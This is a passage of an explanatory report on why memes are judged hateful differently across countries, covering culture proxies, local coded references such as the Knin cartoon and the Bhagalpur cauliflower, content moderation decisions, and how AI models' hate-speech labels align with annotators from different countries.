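Bui and colleagues use each annotator's country as a proxy for culture, which is a common choice. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) looked at 57 papers about culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality in this way. In 28% of the papers, researchers acknowledged that their proxy, whether nationality or something else, was too coarse to capture variation within groups.

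*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) raises a more basic objection, drawn from the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson. Nation states are political constructions shaped by colonial history, migration and economic change, and there is no reason to expect a single coherent culture inside each border. India is the obvious example in Multi3Hate. The Indian annotators were all native Hindi speakers, which leaves out native speakers of Tamil, Bengali and many other languages. Even within this group, 61% were Hindu and 21% were Muslim, and Hindus and Muslims might well read a joke about Islam differently.

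The earlier comparison with random groups separates disagreement between countries from disagreement within them, but both may be partly cultural. When two groups of Indians disagree, the calculation treats the disagreement as noise, although some of it may come from religion, caste, region or generation. The share of disagreement that follows nationality could therefore be smaller than the share that is cultural.

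Smaller groups do not fully solve the problem. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which examines slurs reclaimed by the communities they target, argues that even labels such as "in-group" and "out-group" miss the range of views among people who share an identity. If researchers keep dividing groups, they eventually end up describing individuals. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite worry in some of the papers they surveyed, that researchers may mistake individual preferences for cultural ones.

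Prabhakaran and colleagues test whether a group label is useful by dividing how much people within the group agree with each other by how much they agree with people outside it. A ratio of 1 means the label is little help in predicting how people judge, and a higher ratio means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. In the ratings from 21 countries, Sub-Saharan Africa scored 1.36, North America 1.31 and Western Europe 1.22, all significantly above 1. The "Indian cultural sphere" (India and Singapore) scored 1.04 and the Sinosphere 1.00, so neither label was very informative.

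Age made a difference within some regions. In the Indian cultural sphere, people aged 18 to 30 scored only 0.63, meaning they agreed more with people outside their group than with each other. In the Sinosphere, people over 50 scored 2.23, far higher than the region as a whole. The regional average hides this cohesive older group among people who otherwise agree little with one another. The method does not test single countries. Grouping Singapore with India was questionable, and may be one reason the Indian score was so low.

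The 67% figure for the United States and India is still meaningful, because the American and Indian groups differed by more than chance would explain. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) suggests treating proxies such as language and survey answers as "partial windows" on culture. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of this research, likewise says that nationality can be practically useful but may reinforce stereotypes. Generalizing from these 66 Hindi speakers on a survey website to Indian culture needs more evidence.

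### Moral values and offence

A person's moral values might predict how they will judge a post better than their nationality does. The 2023 study by Davani and colleagues tested this. After rating the comments, participants filled in a questionnaire with 36 statements, such as one about whether everyone should try to comfort people going through something hard. The questionnaire scores each person on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity (avoiding physical or spiritual contamination).

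The team then tested for mediation, in this case whether regions differ in how offensive they find comments because they differ in moral values. They had already shown that ratings differed between regions, and they found that moral scores did too. Scores for care and purity helped to account for the regional differences in ratings, but scores for the other four concerns did not significantly. People who cared more about avoiding harm (care) or contamination (purity) generally found the comments more offensive.

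The effects were small, however. The estimates were 0.034 for care and 0.007 for purity, whereas regional averages ranged from 0.80 in the Sinosphere and Oceania to 1.19 in the Arab countries, on a scale that starts at 0 for "not offensive at all". The study also can't establish what caused what. Participants answered the moral questions after reading dozens of rude comments, which might have influenced their answers.

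Ratings varied far more between individuals than between countries or regions. Individual differences accounted for about 39.5% of the variation, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018).

These percentages mainly reflect how strict people are in general, which makes nationality look almost irrelevant. If Indians and Americans were equally strict but objected to different comments, a model like this would find no difference between the two countries. In Multi3Hate, the American and Indian groups each called some memes hateful that the other did not, so this kind of difference clearly matters for memes. Taking the majority of five answers also evens out some individual quirks, which makes differences between countries stand out.

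Davani and colleagues also split each person's care score into her country's average and her own distance from that average. A person one point above her country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, a highly significant result. The estimate for the country's average was larger (0.27) but not significant, because it was much less certain with only 21 countries to compare. The team takes this difference in significance as evidence that individual values matter more, but the results show only that individual values matter and leave open how much a country's shared values do.

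The results for China don't fit a simple account, because you could not have predicted one study's findings from the other's. The Chinese participants in this study gave the lowest offensiveness ratings of all 21 countries, whereas the Chinese annotators in Multi3Hate labelled more memes hateful than any other group. The different tasks might explain this, since one group rated rude comments in English and the other judged jokes about religion, nationality and gender in Mandarin. Davani and colleagues also suspect that their Chinese sample may have been unusual, because two-thirds of it was between 30 and 50 years old. Their main findings held when they left China out.

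The *D3CODE* analysis used the same ratings to compare moral values with geography more directly. Davani and colleagues grouped participants with similar moral scores into six clusters and applied Prabhakaran and colleagues' measure to each. One cluster scored 1.46, higher than any region, but the other five scored close to 1 or below it, whereas six of the eight regions scored significantly above 1. Agreement was low within every group, partly because the team had chosen half of the comments for being likely to divide people.

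A person's region was generally a better guide to which comments she would object to than her moral profile was. People in the same region must have something else in common that affects how they read a comment, plausibly knowledge of local insults and past events. The regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people, where such knowledge is most likely to matter.

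## How does a meme come to be hateful in one country only?

A meme usually leaves part of its meaning unstated, and readers supply that part from what they already know. If it depends on an event, stereotype or symbol familiar in only one country, people there may see an attack on a group, while people elsewhere see a picture with a harmless or baffling caption.

### The missing premise

Aristotle called an argument with an unstated step an enthymeme. *Mimetics as Digital Culture*, an article that applies the idea to memes, gives the example of a restaurant that requires ties. Someone who says "He isn't wearing a tie, so he can't eat here" has left out the rule, and the listener supplies it.

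Pictures leave even more premises unstated than speech does, because a photograph can't state a rule. *The Unnaturalistic Enthymeme* quotes the philosopher J. Anthony Blair, who wrote that visual arguments typically have "gaps left to be filled in" by their audience. People may fill these gaps with premises specific to their culture, so the same picture can convey different arguments in different places.

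In the joke about Northtown's library, the missing premise is that a library is empty when nobody in town reads. Almost anyone can supply that. But suppose soldiers had once emptied this library by shooting the people in it. Readers who knew about the massacre would take the same photograph and sentence as mocking the dead, while everyone else would still see a feeble joke about reading.

The missing premise can also be a stereotype. One meme in Multi3Hate uses the "Bad Advice Asian" template with a caption that invites someone to bring a dog and then mentions chicken. The American, German and Mexican groups labelled it hateful, but the Indian and Chinese groups did not. The joke presumably depends on the stereotype that East Asians eat dogs, without which the caption is just about a pet and a meal.

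Some premises are familiar almost everywhere. *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (2023) introduced a collection of memes, each with a written explanation of its hateful meaning. One has a caption about a smell of gas and a picture that image-matching software linked to Anne Frank. A reader has to know about the Nazi gas chambers to understand it, but a great many people around the world do. Countries would probably disagree less about this meme than about the one with the dog.

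Knowing about an event is not always enough to understand a hateful meme that refers to it. *ExPO-HM* (2025), a study of AI models that explain hateful memes, describes a meme that uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 to disparage immigrants. The models did not connect the attacks with hostility to immigrants or identify whom the meme was attacking. A reader must also know that some people hold immigrants in general responsible for terrorism. The habit of blaming a particular group for an event can be limited to one country even when the event is known worldwide.

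*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) proposes, more specifically, that a hateful meme combines a false claim with a "presupposed context", an assumption about who is good and who is bad. In its main example, a white police officer shakes hands with a Black child, and the caption praises the officer for "capturing them young". The caption misdescribes a friendly handshake, and the joke relies on the stereotype that Black people are criminals. The paper argues that if the child were white, the connotation would be unclear and people would probably find the meme less hateful.

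This theory fits memes that rely on a stereotype. It fits less well with threats, which are neither true nor false, and with hateful memes that refer to real events. A program built around the theory detected hateful memes better than earlier programs did, but that is only weak evidence about how people read them.

### New Year in Cologne

Bui and colleagues give one example of a meme that only the German group labelled hateful. Its caption, "just in time / for new year in cologne", could be about a holiday trip if read on its own.

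Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints from the night of 31 December 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, according to Bui and colleagues. Witnesses described many of the attackers as North African or Arab, and the assaults set off a national argument about refugee policy. Crimes against refugees in Germany jumped immediately afterwards and rose again after the following New Year's Eve.

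To a German reader, "New Year in Cologne" can mean sexual assault by migrants as well as a party. If the caption appeared over a picture of fireworks, most people would still think of the party. The caption itself contains no accusation, but over a picture of a man whom readers take for a refugee, "just in time" would imply that he has arrived to assault women. Because a meme template normally shows a type of person rather than a particular suspect, the accusation would extend to everyone like him.

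The German annotators were in a good position to make the connection. About 64% of them were in their twenties when they took part in 2024, so they were roughly 11 to 20 years old at the time of the assaults. Newspapers abroad also covered the story, but an American or Mexican annotator would have been less likely to think of it almost nine years later.

This explanation is plausible, but the team did not ask the German annotators for their reasons. A single country can also dissent by chance. If 20% of people in every country found a meme hateful, and five people represented each country, Germany would be the only country where a majority found it hateful about 5% of the time. The chance of this happening in any one country alone would be about 23%. One country dissented on roughly 90 of the 300 memes, and some of those results must be noise. The Cologne meme is a better candidate for a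 cultural difference than most, because anyone who knew about the assaults could have predicted which country would dissent. But Bui and colleagues presumably chose it as an illustration partly because its story was so clear.

### The Knin cartoon

The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision is about a two-minute video rather than a still picture, but it documents unusually well how a local premise works. In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper". In the video, rats overrun a city, decide that they want a "pure rat country" and persecute its residents. A piper lures the rats into a tractor, which vanishes, and everyone lives happily ever after.

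Nobody in the video mentions Serbs. Viewers have to recognise them from a series of details:

| In the video | What a viewer has to know |
|---|---|
| The city's name is Knin, not Hamelin | Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state in Croatia until Croatian forces retook it in 1995, in a campaign called Operation Storm |
| The piper comes from Čavoglave | The village is the birthplace of the singer of Thompson, a band known for an anti-Serb war song |
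| The rats have a favourite song | Its lyrics honour Momčilo Dujić, a Serbian Orthodox priest who led Serbian forces in the Second World War |
| The rats leave in a tractor | Some Serbs fled on tractors, and people use tractors to humiliate and threaten Serbs |

Given those premises, the cartoon compares the Serbs of Knin to vermin and celebrates their expulsion. The war displaced more than 200,000 ethnic Serbs from Croatia, and Croatian forces reportedly executed Serb civilians during Operation Storm. A viewer in Brazil who knew none of this would see a strange remake of a fairy tale.

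The plot also refers to real persecution, because many Croats had lost their homes in Knin when Serb forces controlled it. The cartoon therefore doesn't fit easily with the idea that hateful memes make false claims. But it blames the persecution on an entire ethnic group, including people who had no part in it.

People in the region clearly understood the video. It had more than 380,000 views, and users reported it 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech. One Croatian comment read "Hate is a disease". Yet Meta's reviewers examined the video about 40 times and never found a violation. An automatic system then began rejecting new reports because reviewers had already cleared the post so often.

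All of these reviewers spoke Croatian, so they had probably heard of Operation Storm. The Oversight Board concluded that they had misread the rule as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta tells its reviewers to apply the letter of its policy and not to assess a user's intent. In January 2022, after the Board took up the case, Meta's own policy team decided that the video broke the spirit of the hate speech rule but not its wording, and removed it. The team later decided that the video had broken the wording too.

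Hiring local moderators may not be enough. A local moderator may easily supply the premise a meme leaves unstated and still believe that the rules forbid her to use it.

Meta and the Board also disagreed about whether the video was a threat. Meta argued that the video contained no statement of intent to commit violence and would need a "more overt connection" between the rats and the violent displacement of Serbs. The Board replied that the tractor was that connection. In the original story, the rats follow a magic flute and nobody forces them, whereas a tractor in Knin recalls families fleeing an army.

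The comparison with rats is the stronger part of the Board's argument. A viewer can find a threat only by inferring that someone who celebrates a past expulsion would like another one. The Board thought the post might encourage violence in the long run, but did not expect it to cause imminent harm.

### Cauliflowers in India

In October 1989, during riots in the Bhagalpur district of the Indian state of Bihar, a mob killed more than a hundred Muslims in the village of Logain. Zeeshan Hasan Akhtar, a writer from Bhagalpur, describes in The Caravan's *The Grammar of Hatred* (2026) how the killers threw the bodies into a pit and planted cauliflowers on top to hide the grave.

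On 23 May 2025 the Karnataka branch of India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) posted a picture of the home minister, Amit Shah, smiling and placing a cauliflower on a milestone with the words "Naxalism, Rest in Peace". Naxalism is India's Maoist insurgency, and security forces had just killed one of its leaders, Keshav Rao. The post was a reply to a communist party that had called the killings extrajudicial.

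A viewer who has heard of Logain will think of a mass grave, while one who hasn't might take the cauliflower for a silly substitute for funeral flowers. Even with that knowledge, the post's message is less clear than the Knin cartoon's. *'Cauliflower Over Corpses'* (Ahmad, 2025) reports differing reactions. Kavita Srivastava, the president of a civil liberties group, saw a message to Muslims that what happened in Logain could happen to them. Uday, an activist who has worked with victims of the riots, thought the message was mainly about the Maoists. In his view, the BJP was boasting that the state had treated the Maoists as the mob treated the Muslims, and would do so again.

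This difference could matter to a moderator because Meta's rule protects people based on their religion but not their membership in an insurgency. The post threatens a protected group if Srivastava's reading is right. If Uday's is right, it threatens the Maoists, but it also treats the murder of Muslims as a model to follow, and Meta separately forbids mocking the victims of hate crimes. A moderator could therefore remove the post on either reading, as long as she accepted that the cauliflower referred to Logain.

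Everyone Ahmad quotes about the post condemns it, so the article shows how critics understood it, not how Indians in general did. Many Indians have probably never heard of Logain. A Muslim family from Bihar now living in London would be more likely to recognise the reference than a Hindu teenager in Karnataka. "Hateful in one country only" is therefore a rough description of such a meme, because knowledge of the massacre depends on family, religion and age as well as country.

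Some later uses are less ambiguous. According to The Caravan, anonymous right-wing accounts and politicians increasingly use the massacre to threaten Muslims, with phrases such as "mass cauliflower farming required". They often post these phrases in response to the news or at moments of tension between Hindus and Muslims. The phrase doesn't mention Muslims or violence, but when it is a reply to a news story unrelated to farming, it is hard to read as anything other than a threat.

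People who post cauliflowers only need their audience to connect the vegetable with the massacre, so the symbol works even if the history behind it is not exactly right. A book on the Bhagalpur violence by Warisha Farasat and Pritha Jha, which Ahmad quotes at length, puts the death toll at 116. In its account, the killers moved the bodies from a pond to two wells and then to nearby fields, where the crop was cabbage, not cauliflower.

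### Offensive but not hateful

History can also make a joke hurtful without making it hate speech. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* includes a meme that describes a volcanic eruption as a gift of "baked potatoes". The paper treats it as dark humour, because it makes a false claim without presenting any group as bad. In a town where an eruption had killed hundreds of people, the joke would be cruel, because residents, unlike outsiders, would have known people who died that way. But it still would not demean anyone for their religion, ethnicity or any other part of their identity.

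Researchers often put offensive jokes that aren't hateful in the same class as innocent ones. For example, when Kmainasi and colleagues asked AI models to judge Arabic memes, their instructions defined "not hateful" to include both "offensive-but-not-hateful content" and ordinary humour.

Ordinary annotators may find this distinction hard to apply. One Multi3Hate meme, on the "Success Germany" template, is a complaint about lending Greece taxpayers' money and still being called a Nazi. To understand it, a reader needs to know that Germany occupied Greece in the Second World War, and that some Greeks brought this up when Germany demanded spending cuts during the debt crisis of the 2010s. The German, Mexican, Indian and Chinese groups labelled the meme hateful, but the American group did not.

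Even with both premises supplied, it is hard to tell whom the meme attacks. It could be mocking the Greeks as ungrateful, or the Germans as people who can't escape their past. Some annotators may have reacted mainly to the word "Nazi". Bui and colleagues grouped the reasons Indians and Americans had disagreed, and the historical ones included colonialism, antisemitism, communal violence and discrimination against Latinos. Any of these could make a joke painful, but annotators had no way to record in the survey that a meme was painful but not hateful.

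### Symbols with two histories

In the Cologne and Knin examples, outsiders lack a premise. But with some symbols, people in two places each supply a different premise, and both are correct.

The swastika is the best-known case. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains have used it as a sign of good fortune for more than two thousand years, and a version of it marks Buddhist temples on Japanese maps. The Nazi Party adopted it in 1920, and in Europe it now stands above all for the Holocaust. Some countries ban it. A European moderator who sees a swastika in a greeting for Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, could mistake the greeting for a threat.

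The user's country helps somewhat in judging which meaning a swastika has, but Hindu families also live in Berlin and neo-Nazis also live in Asia. The rest of the picture often helps more. The Nazi version is typically black and tilted, in a white circle on a red background, whereas a Diwali picture may show a swastika in coloured powder beside lamps and flowers. Cropping the picture closely removes much of this evidence.

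Pepe the Frog acquired his hateful meaning much more recently. The American cartoonist Matt Furie created him for a comic in 2005, and by 2015 Pepe was one of the most popular memes on the internet. The alt-right, an American white nationalist movement, began using him as a symbol that year, and some users dressed him as a Nazi or a member of the Ku Klux Klan. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, added Pepe to its database of hate symbols in 2016, but said that most uses of him were not hateful.

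In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong adopted Pepe as a symbol of resistance. After a projectile fired by police injured a young first-aider's eye, people drew Pepe with an injured eye too. The protesters were generally unaware of the alt-right's use of him. This may be because Pepe was already circulating on Chinese social media as "sad frog" in 2014, a year before the alt-right took an interest in him. Hong Kong probably adopted the earlier, harmless Pepe without the later American meaning.

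*They Said Memes Were Harmless — We Found the Ones That Hurt* (Tripathi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) uses Pepe the Frog as an example of an image that seems funny in isolation but is exclusionary or abusive in its cultural context. This is true of some American posts. A moderator who read a Pepe banner in Hong Kong the same way would mistake a protest about police violence for white nationalism, so knowing how the alt-right uses Pepe would make her judgement worse.

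With Hinomoto Oniko, the targets of a slur changed its meaning themselves. Chinese speakers have used the phrase *riben guizi*, or "Japanese devil", as an insult since the Second World War. In 2010, a collision between a Chinese fishing boat and Japanese patrol vessels near disputed islands inflamed anti-Japanese feeling in China. Users of the Japanese forum 2channel then noticed that the phrase's four characters could be read in Japanese as "Hinomoto Oniko", which resembles a woman's name. They invented a woman with that name and drew her to be as charming as possible, with long black hair, a red kimono and demon horns.

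A Chinese reader who sees the four characters under a drawing may recognise only the insult, while a Japanese fan sees the name of a cartoon character. A filter that searches for the slur would flag both the insult and the fan art. Most Chinese speakers would still read the same characters as an attack if someone wrote them under a photograph of Japanese tourists. The drawing was also partly political, since its creators meant it as a retort to Chinese hostility.

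### How local meanings spread and fade

Memes often take on new hateful meanings from whatever people are already arguing about. Bogerts et al. (2025) collected material from 1,675 German-language right-wing channels on the messaging service Telegram and found that the memes tended to play on the most sensitive points of current public debates. The Cologne meme fits this pattern because the assaults had become a shorthand in the argument about refugees. A new controversy can therefore create a new premise within days, and moderators may not add it to their list of symbols for some time.

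Opponents of a symbol can also help spread it. In September 2016 an article on Hillary Clinton's campaign website described Pepe as "a symbol associated with white supremacy". The social scientist Joan Donovan later argued that the frog would probably not have become so widely recognised as an alt-right symbol without the campaign's attention. Similarly, news reports about the cauliflower post warn Muslims and moderators about the threat, but they also explain the code to people who might want to use it. Journalists would find this hard to avoid, because readers who don't know the code can't understand why anyone is upset.

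Meanings can fade as people forget the event. Most of the German annotators were old enough to remember the Cologne assaults, but people who turn 18 in 2030 were three at the time and may see only a caption about a party. Repeating the survey with younger annotators could test this. But a forgotten meaning can also come back. The cauliflower became a common threat online decades after the 1989 massacre, and many of the people who use it are too young to remember the killings.

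A meme's hateful meaning is hard to remove on purpose. Matt Furie, who created Pepe the Frog, killed the character off in a 2017 comic, joined an Anti-Defamation League campaign to give him positive associations, and took legal action against people who used him in hateful material. In 2019 Furie won a $15,000 settlement from the far-right website Infowars over a poster. White nationalists kept using Pepe anyway, and one group of them took its name from a variant called Groyper.

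### Deniable meanings

Someone who leaves the hateful premise unstated can also deny having meant it. People who post cauliflowers, for example, can say they like vegetables. Some American far-right protesters have carried the flag of "Kekistan", a made-up country. The flag copies a Nazi war flag but replaces the red with green and the swastika with another emblem. People who know the original can see the resemblance, but the protesters can still call the flag a joke about an imaginary nation.

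After the Knin decision, the Oversight Board asked Meta to clarify that its rule covers implicit references to protected groups when people would reasonably understand them. Meta accepted this only in part, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*. It said it would remove implicit hate speech if a reviewer passed the post to specialists and they could reasonably understand the user's intent. When Meta can't tell whether a post is hate speech, it leaves the post up.

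One of Meta's examples is a meme captioned "Germany then vs. Germany now", which puts a picture of Adolf Hitler with German children beside one of the former chancellor Angela Merkel with Syrian refugees. A supporter of Merkel could post it to show how much better the country has become, and a neo-Nazi could post it to show how much worse. Both know the same facts about German history, but the premise each supplies is a value judgement, so local knowledge would not tell a moderator which of them had made the meme.

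Meta's caution protects people who share hateful material to condemn it. But it also helps users who hide their meaning well, because a post that seems innocent is less likely to reach a specialist.

The opposite policy, deleting every post that contains the symbol, would be worse for a symbol as ordinary as a cauliflower. Recipes surely outnumber threats, so most of the deleted posts would be harmless.

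Looking up a symbol's history helps only if somebody suspects that it has one. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) describes a system that gathers background knowledge about memes from Wikipedia. While the system builds this collection, the program that writes the search queries already has each meme's correct label and the name of the group under attack. A moderator who comes across a picture of a cauliflower has neither, and may see no reason to search.

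A denial is less convincing when there is evidence from outside the post. The comments under the Knin cartoon showed that viewers had understood whom the rats represented. Timing can also be evidence. One picture of a cauliflower proves very little, but an account that posts one after every report of violence against Muslims probably intends the hateful meaning.

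## Which country's judgement do AI models reproduce?

When judging whether memes were hateful, AI models from 2024 agreed with American annotators more often than with annotators from Germany, Mexico, India or China. This may be partly because the Americans labelled the fewest memes hateful, so any model that rarely finds hate will tend to match them. But leniency can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o, which did best overall, matched German labels far more often than Indian ones even though those two groups were almost equally strict.

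Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for models from late 2026. Tests from July 2026 cover newer models and help explain why they misjudge unfamiliar memes. But each test uses a single set of correct answers, so none can show which country's judgements a model's most closely match.

### The Multi3Hate tests

Bui and colleagues gave their 300 memes to five large vision-language models (VLMs): OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and three models that anyone can download, Qwen2-VL, LLaVA OneVision and InternVL2. They gave each model the United Nations definition of hate speech, which the annotators had also read, and asked it to choose between "hate" and "non-hate". The prompts contained no labelled examples, an approach known as zero-shot testing.

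A small change in a prompt can change a model's answer, so the team wrote six English prompts, combining three phrasings of the question with both orders of the two possible answers. The memes came in all five languages, and the team tested each one with and without a typed copy of the caption in the prompt. Five models, five languages and two kinds of input gave 50 combinations, and the team averaged the results for each combination over the six prompts.

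The model agreed most with the American majority labels in 42 of the 50 combinations, and least with the Indian labels in 30 and the Chinese labels in 19. On the English memes, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels, 72.2% of the German, 69.2% of the Mexican, 68.7% of the Chinese and 63.1% of the Indian.

The Indian annotators read the memes in Hindi, so it is fairer to compare their labels with the ones GPT-4o gave to the Hindi memes. On those, GPT-4o matched 69.7% of the American labels and 65.4% of the Indian ones. Using the Hindi memes narrowed the gap between the two, mainly because GPT-4o agreed less with the Americans.

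Gemini 1.5 Pro accounted for most of the eight exceptions. For example, when it judged the Chinese memes without a typed caption, it matched 66.0% of the Mexican labels but 60.8% of the American ones. Its results also varied a lot with the wording of the question, especially for the Hindi memes.

The American score was significantly higher than the lowest score in 39 combinations, and significantly higher than the second-highest in 18. Bui and colleagues tested significance by comparing results across the six prompts. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one wording, but weaker evidence that it would hold for other memes, because every prompt used the same 300 memes.

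The published figures also allow a rough estimate of which country GPT-4o matched when two disagreed, since its answer could match only one of them. The American and German groups disagreed on about 66 memes. GPT-4o matched the Americans on about 38 of these and the Germans on about 28, a difference that could easily be chance. The American and Indian groups disagreed on about 99, and GPT-4o matched the Americans on about 69, which is much harder to explain by chance.

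### American or just lenient?

The American group labelled 51% of the memes hateful, fewer than any other group. A model that labels few memes hateful will therefore tend to agree more with the American labels for that reason alone.

Suppose that a model flags 45% of the memes. Even if every meme it flags is one that the Americans also labelled hateful, it must still miss the other 6%, so it can match at most 94% of their labels. The Chinese group labelled 63% hateful, so the same model must miss at least 18% and can match at most 82%. In general, a model that flags a share *m* of the memes can match a group that labels a share *h* hateful on at most

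1 − |*h* − *m*|

of them. The next table applies this limit to all five countries and compares it with GPT-4o's results on the English memes.

| Country | Labelled hateful | Most that a model flagging 45% could match | GPT-4o matched | Points below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 94% | 75.8% | 18.2 |
| Mexico | 55% | 90% | 69.2% | 20.8 |
| Germany | 59% | 86% | 72.2% | 13.8 |
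| India | 60% | 85% | 63.1% | 21.9 |
| China | 63% | 82% | 68.7% | 13.3 |

If GPT-4o really flagged 45% of the memes, it came closer to the highest agreement possible at that rate with the Chinese and German labels than with the American ones. Part of this difference is also automatic, because a stricter group labels fewer memes harmless, which leaves fewer for the model to flag wrongly. Adjusting for this makes the three countries about equal. Leniency alone could then explain why GPT-4o matched the American labels more often than the German and Chinese ones.

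The 45% is an assumption, though, because Bui and colleagues' main results show how often the models agreed with each country, not how many memes they flagged. GPT-4o could have flagged anywhere from about 32% to 75% of the memes and received the same scores. If it flagged 55%, leniency could not fully explain why it agreed more with American judgements than with Chinese ones.

Some of the other models do look lenient. With typed captions on the English memes, Qwen2-VL matched about 71% of the American labels, 65% of the Mexican, 62% of the German, and 58% of the Indian and Chinese, which is almost exactly the order of the countries from least to most strict.

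InternVL2's results on the Hindi memes are a more extreme case. Without typed captions, it matched 48% of the American labels, 43% of the Indian, 42% of the German and 41% of the Chinese. A program that called every meme harmless would have matched 49%, 40%, 41% and 37%. InternVL2 probably couldn't read much of the Hindi and usually answered "non-hate". This result still counts as one of the 42 combinations in which a model agreed most with the United States, so the figure of 42 overstates how often the models shared American judgement.

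Leniency could explain only about one percentage point of the gap between Germany and India, because their annotators labelled 59% and 60% of the memes hateful, respectively. GPT-4o matched the German labels nine points more often. The two groups disagreed on about 94 memes, and GPT-4o matched the German label on about 61 of those and the Indian label on about 33. Noisy labels are not a good explanation for India's low score either, because the Indian annotators agreed with one another slightly more than the Mexican annotators did.

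GPT-4o therefore reproduced India's judgements less well than those of the other countries. The evidence that it reproduced the United States' judgements better than Germany's is much weaker.

### How American is GPT-4o?

GPT-4o matched 63.1% of the Indian labels, slightly fewer than the American annotators' labels did (67%). That is only slightly better than a program that called every meme hateful, which would match 60%.

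GPT-4o did not match the American group very closely, however. Five Germans who had read a translation matched 78% of the American labels, slightly more than GPT-4o did working from the original. A second group of Americans would probably have matched a little over 80%, judging by how much the American annotators agreed with one another.

GPT-4o's errors also have the wrong pattern for a bad copy. If it had reproduced the American labels and made random mistakes on 24.2% of the memes, it would have matched

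0.758 × 0.78 + 0.242 × 0.22 ≈ 0.64

or about 64% of the German labels. (The second term covers the memes on which a mistake about the American label happens to produce the German one.) By the same calculation, it would have matched about 59% of the Indian labels. It actually matched 72.2% and 63.1%. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o was usually right about memes on which the countries agreed and made many of its mistakes on memes that divided people everywhere.

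Research on written posts supports this. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that disagreement among annotators about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a language model would agree with a particular annotator, ahead of the annotator's gender, race and education. Within a dataset, different models usually agreed most with the same demographic group, but that group changed from one dataset to the next. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) also found large differences between datasets and models, with correlations between model and human labels for offensive language ranging from 0.47 to 0.85.

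Neither study compared countries, but both are a reason not to generalise from 300 memes on American-influenced topics. With another collection, the same models might have agreed most with another country. However, other evidence besides Multi3Hate also suggests that models lean towards the United States and similar countries. Bui and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues found a bias towards English-speaking cultures when they tested language models on text alone.

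Bui and colleagues compared models with more than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) with smaller versions of the same models. The larger ones matched the American labels 5.5 percentage points more often on average, but the Indian and Chinese labels only about one point more often, so larger models did not necessarily have broader judgement. The smaller version of Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, agreed slightly more with the Mexican labels than with the American ones.

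### Missing the reference

A model that labels the Cologne meme harmless might have missed the link between New Year in Cologne and the assaults of 2015, or it might have recognised the link and still classed the joke as acceptable. Multi3Hate can't separate these cases, because the models output only "hate" or "non-hate".

*MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models to explain memes in their own words. It contains 768 Chinese and 485 English memes, mostly about anime, comics, games and related internet culture. People familiar with those subjects wrote reference explanations, which the team turned into checklists of about 12 items per meme. The items cover what is visible, who or what is shown, the background knowledge needed to understand the joke, and how the joke works. An explanation is complete only if it covers every item.

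One meme shows an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette. The official is Zhuge Liang, and the Oscar is for pretending to be sad when he mourns his rival Zhou Yu in a famous story. A model described the picture correctly but failed to recognise Zhuge Liang and interpreted the meme as being about political scheming.

All 26 models covered the visible content more often than the background knowledge. These are the results for some of the best-known ones:

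| Model | Covered the visible content | Covered the background | Complete, English memes | Complete, Chinese memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 49.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 55.1% | 53.4% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.7% | 50.9% | 54.2% | 28.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.1% | 54.5% | 46.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 65.1% | 42.8% | 33.0% | 25.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is hard to interpret because the team also used that model to turn the reference explanations into checklists and to score the answers. However, a checklist item counted only if GPT-5.1 also marked it as covered, and the combined scores matched human scoring well on a sample.

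The models did worse on the Chinese memes mainly because they lacked background knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about five percentage points lower on the Chinese memes than on the English ones for visible content, and about 22 points lower for background. But the Chinese jokes may simply have been more obscure, since the two sets come from different websites and 59% of the Chinese memes were about anime, comics or games, compared with 36% of the English ones.

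Some of the missing knowledge is easy to supply. Wang and colleagues built a system that identifies the characters in a meme and then searches the web for them. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete explanations from 40.9% to 47.8%. But it made the four models the team studied in detail slightly worse at describing the picture, perhaps because the search results distracted them.

Gaps of this kind would matter even more for memes like the cauliflower, whose hateful meaning depends entirely on the background. A model can describe the vegetable correctly and still miss the threat. But MemeBench is not about hate speech, and a model may recognise a massacre that newspapers have covered more easily than a minor anime character.

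Models made in China also did better on the English memes than on the Chinese ones. Neither of the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus explained more of the Chinese memes than GPT-5.6 Sol. There is still weak evidence of a home advantage. Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller OpenAI model, explained about the same share of memes completely overall, but Qwen3.6-Plus did better on the Chinese memes (25.5% against 22.3%) and worse on the English ones (33.0% against 36.5%).

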